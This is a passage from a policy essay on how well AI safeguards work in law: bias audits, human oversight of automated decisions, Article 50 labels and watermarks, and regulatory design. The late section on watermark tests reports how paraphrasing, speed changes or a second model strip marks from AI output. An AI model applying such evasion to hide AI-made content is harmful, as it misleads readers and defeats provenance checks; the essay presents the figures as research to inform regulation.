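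Colorado's legislature passed a broader law in 2024. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, including hiring, and to assess the impact of their systems. In August 2025, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 so that they could reconsider it.

California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, treat anti-bias testing as evidence in discrimination cases. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the tests were, what they found, and how the employer responded. Testing can therefore help an employer's defence, and not testing can hurt it. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes growing pressure on employers there.

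California's rule makes better use of an imperfect technique than a fixed yearly calculation does. Unlike the Texas safe harbour for red-teaming, it considers the quality of the testing, so an employer that tested its tool with random numbers, or found a serious disparity and ignored it, should get little credit. But someone must first bring a case, and California does not require employers to publish the figures that would help a rejected applicant decide whether to sue. That applicant would be better off with both New York's published records and California's rule on how to weigh them.

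## Human oversight of automated decisions in Europe

In New York, an employer can avoid the bias audit if human judgement carries enough weight alongside the software's score. Under European law, too, whether an organisation may use software to refuse someone a loan or a job can depend on whether a person took part in the decision.

### What Article 22 and Article 14 require

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank whose software rejects loan applications without human involvement needs one of the article's exceptions, such as the applicant's explicit consent. If an employee makes the final decision, the restriction may not apply. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human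 oversight of government algorithms*, points out that such rules give organisations a reason to add an employee who approves whatever the software recommends. European data protection authorities have addressed this in guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", but Green found no policy that defined "meaningful" precisely.

Article 14 of the AI Act is more detailed and covers high-risk systems, such as hiring software. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The European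 Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies its human oversight requirements "as appropriate and proportionate" and does not specify what share of errors an overseer should catch. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

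The duty on automation bias is especially hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that it makes providers responsible for awareness when many causes of the bias lie with deployers. A software company can put a warning on the screen, but it cannot give a bank's staff more time for each application. An authority would also struggle to prove that the bias had occurred, because a recruiter who accepts the software's rejection of a candidate may have deferred to the software or agreed with it. Awareness may not help much either, since Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the machine.

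The EU's July regulation postponed Article 14 and other high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 or later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies.

### When an editor's review replaces a label

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required deployers to label AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, such as politics or public health. They can leave out the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

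According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the Commission's guidelines require the person doing this review to have relevant expertise, be identifiable, and have the power to approve, change or reject the text. A skim before publication is not enough. But Freshfields reports that under the code of practice on marking, deployers need only name the person with editorial responsibility and document their arrangements for review, without recording each review.

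This makes a skim hard to detect. An editor who approved 120 articles in an eight-hour day would have had four minutes for each, but an inspector who saw only the editor's name and a sound written procedure would not know that. A compulsory record of reviews could become a formality, and it would burden newspapers that publish hundreds of items a day. Naming a responsible editor also gives that person a reason to be careful. Even so, readers lose the label because of a review that nobody may be able to verify. A publisher could address this cheaply by logging the time spent and the changes made for a random sample of articles.

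### From an error to its correction

For oversight to correct an error, the reviewer must have time to examine the case, notice that something is wrong, know the right answer, have the authority to change the decision, and use that authority. In the table's invented example, software decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 100 wrong. Each percentage is the share of the errors reaching a step that pass it.

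| Step | Share that pass | Errors still on the way to correction |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer has time to examine the case | 80% | 80 |
| Notices that something is wrong | 60% | 48 |
| Knows the right answer | 80% | 38 |
| Has authority to change the decision | 90% | 35 |
| Changes it | 80% | 28 |

No single step looks especially weak, but 72 of the 100 errors remain. Even if 90% passed each step, 41 would remain. Articles 14 and 26 address most of these steps by requiring understanding, competence, authority and support, but an organisation could make a reasonable effort at each step and still miss most errors.

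The reviewer can also introduce errors. If the reviewer in the example wrongly overturned 3% of the 900 correct decisions, that would add 27 errors and cancel almost all the benefit. If the software made only 20 errors in 1,000 cases, the same reviewer would have to wrongly overturn fewer than about six in every 1,000 correct decisions to reduce the total number of errors.

Some errors matter far more than others, so counting them is not always the right test. A reviewer who restored 28 families' incomes and caused 27 small overpayments would have done a great deal of good. Experiments on oversight usually measure average performance, so they can miss this kind of benefit.

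### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany complete two tasks. In one, participants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back. They then became the applicants for imaginary jobs and loans.

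The researchers then trained software to predict from personal details who would do well. The "generic" version used gender and nationality, while the "fair" version used neither. The generic version favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from the fair software, and a third from the generic software. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers warned those with the generic software that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

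The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic software, which was discriminatory, as the fair software. Those who decided without software tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair software and turned into discrimination against women with the generic software. The generic software also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair software did not remove bias over nationality.

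These overseers often overrode the software. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Warning the overseers about automation bias would therefore have been the wrong remedy. The finding also undermines a common test of oversight. Some official guidance treats near-constant agreement with the software as a sign that a decision is really automated. These overseers would have passed that test easily, but the software still changed which groups they favoured.

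The overseers failed to act on the bias even though the researchers had told them about it. Money may partly explain this, since most participants would have earned more by following either version of the software every time. In later interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well, both of which an employer could provide.

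The experiment put human reviewers at a disadvantage because they saw the same six characteristics that the generic software used. They could not draw on knowledge the software lacked, which is often the best reason to involve a person. A recruiter who has met the candidates might do better, or might introduce new biases. There is little evidence from real hiring, and Kaya and Bogers (2026) say that few studies compare the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted decisions.

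The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) publicised the result in January 2025, five months after the AI Act entered into force, writing that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination" and may perpetuate it.

### When people make a machine's answers worse

Oversight can also fail when nobody is prejudiced. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to what European lawmakers have in mind.

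The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. People working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. That loss was 0.27 when the task was to choose between fixed options, as in most decisions about loans or benefits.

When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone, by 0.46. But when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

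One research team used the same method for several tasks, with very different results. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. People must have changed at least four correct AI answers to wrong ones in every 100 reviews. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. People must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 pictures. Both tasks used the same interface, so a regulator who inspected only the screen and the override button could not have told which group would oversee the AI well.

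Newer AI has not removed the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined 420 papers on generative AI, which includes the language models behind chatbots. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35. This loss is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap widely, so the difference is weak evidence that oversight has become harder.

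AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures. The researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage, so some figures are probably wrong. Such mistakes are less likely to explain the main result, because it closely agrees with the earlier study, which covered almost entirely different experiments.

If the law rules out full automation, a bank must choose between an employee with software and an employee without it. People performed better with software in both meta-analyses, so these findings do not show that Article 22 makes decisions worse. The unfavourable comparison, with software alone, matters to legislators deciding whether to require a person at all. They might reasonably accept somewhat lower average accuracy so that applicants can explain unusual circumstances to someone. But they should not expect the person to make decisions more accurate, particularly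 when an organisation bought the software because it outperformed staff.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green goes further and argues that oversight rules can make people less safe. The argument starts from 41 policy documents on governments' use of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, as Article 22 does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. The sample includes laws from many countries but is not representative, because ten of the documents concern two types of controversial American risk-assessment tool.

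According to Green, all three approaches assume that people can oversee automated decisions well, but most research suggests they do it badly. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk-assessment software, but usually to detain people it had recommended for release. A right to ask for human review after an automated decision helps only those who know about it and have the means to use it, and they may be harmed before the decision is corrected.

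The second part of the argument is that human oversight can shift blame. Officials who believe that a human check makes a flawed tool acceptable may adopt one they would otherwise have rejected, then blame the employee who used it when it fails. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, investigators using the tool their department's leaders had chosen would have had to reject 24 of every 25 matches.

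Article 14 of the AI Act guards against such errors by requiring two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. If each of them wrongly accepted 40% of false matches, and their errors were independent, only 16% would get past both. But the requirement does not apply to police, border or asylum authorities where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The London evidence suggests that police need the second check as much as anyone.

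Green would require government agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would first explain in writing why the tool suits the decision. It would then show by experiment that people can oversee the tool, testing first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve new surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the tool.

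The proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, which chooses the tool and controls the working conditions. But a small town could not easily run two rounds of experiments, and staff may behave differently once the experiment is over. While an agency gathers evidence, public servants would continue to make the decisions unaided, even though Green accepts that algorithms can be more accurate and fairer than they are.

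A cheaper test would be to slip cases with known errors into reviewers' ordinary work and count how many they catch, before any decision takes effect. If they caught 28 out of 100, their true detection rate would probably be between 20% and 38%, which is precise enough to show that the check was weak.

The blame argument applies less to the AI Act than to many of the policies Green surveyed. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor high-risk systems. If they have reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the authorities. The organisation therefore keeps legal duties of its own, and the law makes some provision for failure. But someone must first notice the failure, and neither article requires an organisation to test whether its overseers would notice it.

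### How to make oversight work better

People do catch errors in some settings. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's mistakes. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes drivers who have taken over from autonomous cars in dangerous situations, and users who have spotted false statements by chatbots. In several of these cases, the person had information the machine lacked or had misread. A driver can see the road, and a user who knows a subject can recognise a false claim about it, but a clerk who sees only a risk score has little basis for disagreeing with it.

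Better interfaces can help. Some ask reviewers to make a provisional decision before they see the machine's recommendation, so that they can compare the two, an approach Green considers promising. Explanations of the machine's reasoning have a more mixed record. Several studies that Green cites found that explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and in 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on the performance of human–AI systems. Their 2026 analysis links explanations to larger gains over people working alone. Explanations may work better with generative AI, but the experiments that included explanations may also have differed in other ways.

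Training reduces some automation bias but does not eliminate it. Practice alone may not help. The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Some agencies require staff to justify each override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. This probably prevents some bad overrides, but it also gives busy employees a reason to let a wrong decision stand.

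Selective review looks more promising because it gives reviewers more time for doubtful cases. Suppose a reviewer has 40 hours for 1,000 cases, or 2.4 minutes each. If the software could pick out 200 doubtful cases that contained 80% of its errors, the reviewer could spend 12 minutes on each of those. The other 20% of errors would get no review, and the method fails if the software is often confident when it is wrong. The 800 unreviewed cases would be solely automated decisions, so Article 22 could prohibit the arrangement unless an exception applied. A rule meant to protect people could therefore push an organisation to review every case briefly rather than concentrate on the doubtful ones.

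The evidence for dividing work between people and AI is encouraging but limited. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned them separate parts of a task in advance, and the average gain in those experiments could easily have been due to chance. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, but it cannot show that the division caused the difference.

### The demand for human control

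Human oversight still has political appeal despite doubts about it. On 30 November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others concern openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good.

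Burnham was mainly concerned with AI that could improve itself without human direction, a very different problem from software that scores loan applications. The experiments on recruiters and hotel reviews cannot show whether engineers could control self-improving AI. But the first guardrail depends on the same steps, and errors are likely to be harder to notice when the system works faster than its overseers and knows more than they do. The guardrail on independent checks could help if the experts tested the overseers as well as the AI, for example by measuring how often engineers detected a planted fault and how long they took to stop the system. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and could include such a test.

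## How misjudging a technique changes what gets regulated

The table compares the six safeguards on the five meanings of "it works".

| Safeguard | Accurate in normal use | Survives ordinary changes | Resists deliberate evasion | Reaches those who do not comply | Reduces the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermarks (EU) | Fairly, on long passages | Survives light edits, often lost in paraphrase | No | No | Not shown |
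| Marks on images, audio and video (California) | Yes | Images and video usually; audio and metadata often fail | Skilled attackers usually succeed | No | Only if platforms show the marks |
| Red-teaming (frontier laws) | Finds real faults, but a clean result proves little | Misses faults that appear in untested uses | Persistent attackers find what testers missed | No | Sometimes; it has stopped a release |
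| Content filters (China, California) | Good on clear cases, mixed on suicide | Can weaken in long conversations | The best ones delay experts | No | Plausible for weapons, unclear for suicide |
| Bias audits (New York City) | Imprecise for small groups | New applicants or settings can change the result | Employers can choose data or withhold results | No | Not shown |
| Human oversight (EU) | Depends on what the reviewer knows | Weakens under a heavy caseload | A token reviewer can look like a real one | No | Did not prevent discrimination in the main experiment |

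No safeguard does well on all five questions, and none reaches people who operate outside the rules. Among the main laws behind these safeguards, only China's chatbot standard sets a required success rate.

The right remedy depends on why a technique fails. Some techniques fail in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to cheat. Rewording removes a text watermark, a change of speed removes an audio watermark, and a busy reviewer misses the machine's errors. Penalties for evasion don't prevent these failures, so lawmakers need a better technique or protection for the people hurt by the current one's errors.

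Good image watermarks and the best weapons filters work in ordinary use and fail mainly against people determined to get around them. Lawmakers can rely on them for routine purposes, but not as the last safeguard against a serious crime.

In other cases the technique works well enough, but people fail to apply it. Platforms often leave marked content unlabelled, and New York City's enforcement department missed most of the possible violations that state auditors found at the same companies. Better watermarks or a better formula for impact ratios would solve neither problem.

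### Paper compliance

If a law requires a technique without specifying what it must achieve, a company can comply by adopting the technique in name only. Nemecek and colleagues explain why AI companies might do this with watermarks. Announcing a watermark costs little and earns goodwill, but making a strong one is expensive and risky. If a company publishes its detector, people can use it to remove or forge the mark, and if it keeps the detector private, it must build a secure detection service for outsiders. A company that acts before its competitors may lose users to them, and one that expects the next government to repeal the rules has little reason to invest.

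For a precedent outside AI, Nemecek and colleagues cite a 1992 article by the sociologist Lauren Edelman on how American organisations responded to vaguely worded civil rights law. Many set up equal-opportunity offices and written procedures, which showed courts and the public that they were trying to comply, whether or not their hiring changed.

The clearest AI example is New York's bias audit, since one published audit used randomly generated scores. The evidence on watermarks is weaker. OpenAI held back a working text watermark before Article 50 applied, much as Nemecek and colleagues would predict. But it later published how often its new detector fails, which a company interested only in appearances would be unlikely to do.

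### Safe harbours that reward weak tests

A safe harbour can turn nominal compliance into a legal defence. Suppose a data protection law offered one to companies that "use differential privacy", a method of adding random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that the privacy this provides depends on settings that the user chooses. In the simplest version, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^ε. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.1. If ε is 10, it is about 22,000, which guarantees almost nothing. The safe harbour would cover companies using either setting.

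The Texas safe harbour for red-teaming is better designed, because it protects a firm only from penalties for violations the firm discovers. Suppose a firm has five hidden violations, each carrying a $200,000 penalty. A thorough test costs $500,000 and finds 80% of them, while a cheap one costs $10,000 and finds 10%. On average, the thorough test protects the firm from $800,000 in penalties and the cheap one from $100,000, so the thorough test is worth the extra cost. With only two violations, the cheap test would save the firm more money. If the law protected every firm that had run any test, the cheap test would always save more.

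This argument is based on firms' incentives, not their observed behaviour. To test it, researchers would have to compare states with and without such a rule, looking at how much firms spend on testing and how many faults they find.

### Labels that make other content seem genuine

Labelling some content can change how people judge the rest. When some false headlines carry warnings, people are more likely to believe unlabelled ones, apparently because they assume someone has checked them. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), it persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

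When a platform labels some AI-made pictures, viewers have reason to trust the unlabelled ones a little more. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pictures on a platform are AI-made and the platform labels 100 of them. Of the 900 unlabelled pictures, 100 are AI-made, or 11%, compared with 20% of all the pictures. But a viewer who assumes that the labels catch everything will be wrong about one unlabelled picture in nine. It is a worse mistake to conclude that a caption is true because the picture is real, since a real photograph of an old flood can accompany a false report of a new one.

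In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested how labelling AI-made images affects what people believe. They asked 1,354 people to judge news posts that combined true or false claims with AI-made or human-made images. Labelling the AI-made images reduced belief in the false claims shown with them, but it also reduced belief in true claims shown with them and increased belief in false claims shown with human-made images. An earlier experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues had found that labels reduced belief in AI-made images, but it could not have detected either side effect because it used only misleading AI-made images.

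Whether labels do more good than harm depends on what people see in their feeds. For example, a label might lead 20 more viewers in every 100 to reject a false claim with an AI image, but five more to accept a false claim with a real photograph. Labels would then increase the number of false beliefs if viewers saw more than four false claims with real photographs for each one with a labelled AI image. An experiment cannot settle this if the researchers choose the mix of posts.

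Labels on text may have less effect of either kind. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about public policy. Telling them that an AI model had written it did not significantly change how persuasive it was. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of adults in the United Kingdom, which represents the population better than the volunteer panels in many earlier studies. The label made an article seem less accurate but otherwise had limited effects.

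The evidence of side effects is therefore fairly good for images. It supports Senator Becker's argument for dropping California's optional visible label, but hidden marks could have the same side effects once platforms display them.

### Rules that wait for standards

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 regulation, is the best-documented case of a technical gap changing the law. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 or later. The EU justified this by citing both the late standards and delays in setting up the national authorities that would supervise companies.

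In November 2025 the European Commission proposed tying the start of these rules to the availability of standards or other support tools. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties would have applied at most six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that the tools were ready. The Council and the European Parliament rejected this mechanism and chose fixed dates. That was wise, because companies help write technical standards, and the Commission's plan would have given a company that wanted to delay the law a reason to slow the standards down.

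The postponement will have effects beyond 2027. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could still be on sale to private employers in 2032 with no duty to build in human oversight. Few tools may stay exempt that long, since companies often change their software. But the exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and put off improvements.

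Missing standards cannot fully explain the delay. Providers of existing systems got only four extra months to start marking AI-generated content, although marking had no agreed standard either. The drafters also worried about the cost of the high-risk rules, and they weakened a duty that needs no technical standard. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

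Postponement is sometimes reasonable, because companies may comply only on paper if a duty begins before anyone knows how to meet it. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that work on the European standards is continuing. If the standards are late again, lawmakers will have to either enforce the duties without them or postpone the rules a second time.

### When a rule does not fit the harm

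Guha and colleagues, mostly Stanford lawyers and computer scientists, argue more broadly that AI regulation has its own alignment problem. In AI research, "alignment" refers to the problem of making a system pursue the goals people intend. A rule may fail to reduce the harm that prompted it, which the group calls regulatory mismatch, or it may serve one public value at the expense of another, which they call value conflict.

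They examined four common proposals, asking whether the necessary technology exists and whether a government could run the scheme.

| Proposal | Technical obstacle | Institutional obstacle | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: publish facts about a system | Developers may be unable to explain or predict its behaviour | Officials must know what to ask for and how to check it | Heavy burdens for little benefit |
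| Registration: report systems to the government | The criteria may not track risk | Large numbers of systems, evasion and overlapping agencies | Less independent evaluation |
| Licensing: get permission first | It is hard to set standards that suit every use | Supervision and enforcement are difficult | Protection for established companies |
| Auditing: have someone verify a system | Experts disagree about what to measure | Auditors may not be independent | High costs |

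Guha and colleagues doubt that disclosure would work as well for AI as it has in financial markets, even though it looks easy because companies handle most of it themselves. When a listed company publishes its accounts, analysts interpret them, investors can sell their shares, and shareholders can sue over false statements. A rejected job applicant who finds an employer's bias audit usually has no analyst to interpret it and no way to choose a different hiring tool.

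Licensing requires far more from a government. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a summary of the same research, estimates that creating an agency and agreeing on criteria would take months, if not years. Staffing the agency would also be hard, since fewer than 1% of 2022 AI PhD graduates went into public service.

Audits need agreed standards, which can take decades to develop. American agencies began research on automated fingerprint matching in 1967 and published important standards in 1986 and 1993, but officials did not collect all ten fingerprints at every visa office until 2008. New York City delayed its bias audit law twice because so many people asked what it required. Even Guha and colleagues wrote that the law uses the four-fifths rule to decide whether a tool discriminates, though it sets no such threshold.

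Their best example of a conflict between values also concerns bias. Testing for racial bias requires data on race, which privacy rules discourage organisations from collecting. Of 25 US federal agencies asked to assess racial equity, 21 reported data problems. Legislators can settle such a conflict openly. The EU's July regulation lets more companies process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but only when other data is not enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

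Biological weapons are the main example of regulatory mismatch. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that chatbots had given students without scientific training alarming information about pandemics within an hour. In response, some people called for limits on AI models. Guha and colleagues found similar information on Wikipedia and argued that inspecting the laboratories that make genetic material might prevent more harm.

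Their view of what the models could add is now out of date, as Anthropic's pause on releasing new frontier models suggests. But the argument about laboratories has become stronger. A check at the laboratory works whichever model a criminal has used, including one with no filter.

Some critics also suspect that rules on AI outputs displace rules on laboratories, scammers or abusers, but this is still a hypothesis. Guha and colleagues show how legislators could choose a badly matched rule, but not that they gave up a better one to do so. Proving that would require evidence of a bill, budget or investigation that officials dropped because they thought a technical safeguard had solved the problem. Committees have limited time, so it may well happen. However, the European regulation that postponed the high-risk rules also banned AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent,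 which suggests that legislators can deal with techniques and harms together.

### When a law can force better technology

Legislators sometimes get results by demanding what engineers cannot yet supply. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by about 90% by the mid-1970s. Manufacturers protested that they lacked the technology. The government postponed the deadlines more than once, but most new American cars had catalytic converters from the 1975 model year, and emissions per car fell sharply.

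Article 50 has already changed what AI companies do. Anthropic added its text watermark to comply with it, and OpenAI announced one after years of hesitation. This is strong evidence that a law can make companies use a technique, but weaker evidence that it can improve one, because OpenAI had been held back more by reluctance to release a watermark than by difficulty making one.

The comparison with cars works best when a regulator can measure the result. American officials could measure grams of pollutant per mile in a standard test and keep a failing car model off the market. Article 50 has no equivalent figure. Unlike exhaust gas, people who want to remove a watermark can also adapt by trying new methods, so a deadline cannot produce a watermark that withstands every attack.

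Legal pressure could still achieve a lot. Audio watermarks that survive a change of speed are a sensible target, and Anthropic's progress with weapons filters suggests that filters can improve quickly. An audit that satisfies every definition of fairness is a less promising target, because some of the definitions conflict.

### When pessimism blocks a workable rule

Lawmakers can also expect too little of a technique. Besides their small test of four watermarks, Nemecek and colleagues ran a much larger test with about 500 marked outputs of each kind. They set each detector to flag about 1% of unmarked, unedited content, and kept that setting after making ordinary edits.

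| Watermark | Detected before editing | Detected after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 86.6% | Paraphrase: 6.4%; summary: 32.9% |
| Audio | 100% | Changed speed: 2.8%; added noise: 93.4% |
| Images | 100% | JPEG compression: 100%; added noise: 100% |
| Video | 100% | Changed speed: 100%; added noise: 97.8% |

The result for summaries is even worse than it looks, because the detector also flagged 27.5% of summaries of unmarked text. The audio result for noise is much better than in the small test, where only one clip in five passed. The researchers had lowered the detection threshold from the published 0.5 to 0.127, and the detector still flagged none of the noisy clips without a watermark. The watermark had looked weak partly because the published threshold was badly chosen.

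A legislator who had seen only the results for text might conclude that watermarks don't work, and oppose requiring companies to mark pictures, which they could easily do. California's legislators may have made a mild version of this mistake in SB 1000 when they extended the feasibility clause to the whole marking duty, though it is unclear whether doubts about watermarks led to that wording.

Reuel and colleagues judged Article 50's marking requirements "currently unrealizable", a view that could have done more damage. If European lawmakers had agreed and exempted text, OpenAI would have had much less reason to release a watermark or publish its detection rates. Pessimism is also convenient for companies that want to avoid regulation, so legislators should ask which technique and kind of content a warning is about.

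### Writing rules that allow for failure

The most direct remedy is to state a required performance level. Nemecek and colleagues suggest that in settings such as elections and education, a detector should find at least 90% of marked content after ordinary edits while wrongly flagging at most 1% of unmarked content. For critical uses, they would require at least 95% and at most 0.1%. They want the same levels for every medium so people can compare results.

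In their own test, the image and video watermarks met the 90% level, but the text watermark missed it even before anyone edited the text. A single level would therefore keep text watermarks out of schools and elections, or force companies to improve them, perhaps beyond what is possible. A separate level for each medium would be less elegant but more realistic. For text, a law could set one level for unedited passages of a given length and require providers to publish the rates for edited text.

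A numerical standard alone gives companies a reason to prepare for the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the standard laboratory test for years, until independent researchers measured their emissions on the road. Nemecek and colleagues therefore want accredited outsiders to test watermarks before release, at intervals afterwards, and again after a serious failure. The United States already does something similar for encryption products, which private laboratories test before NIST validates the results.

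Testers also need the right incentives. Guha and colleagues suggest paying auditors from a common pool, so that they don't depend on the companies they judge, and creating a body to oversee them, like the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. These changes would address the main criticism of Anthropic's draft bill, but they would cost money.

Review dates suit techniques that change quickly. The AI Act requires regular reviews of its list of banned practices, and the July regulation shows that lawmakers can extend that list as well as relax other rules. But every review gives companies another chance to lobby for delay. Reviewers would be harder to sway if they had a record of what had gone wrong, which is one reason Guha and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harmful incidents.

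The remaining option is to write duties that do not depend on the technique. Nemecek and colleagues passed 250 watermarked texts through a second AI model that added no watermark, and the original detector then recognised only 6.8% of them. A rule that applied only to text with a detectable watermark would miss nearly all of these texts, but a ban on fraud would still cover any that were used to defraud someone.

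The European ban on sexual images requires providers to have adequate safeguards. It also prohibits people from deliberately using AI to make the images, whether or not the system had safeguards. Illinois similarly prohibits employers from using AI to discriminate, regardless of what an audit found.

Rules about outcomes are harder to evade with paperwork, but they usually take effect only after someone has been harmed, and the victim or the authorities must find out who was responsible. They therefore work best alongside duties to keep records and to tell people when software has judged them, neither of which requires the software to be accurate.
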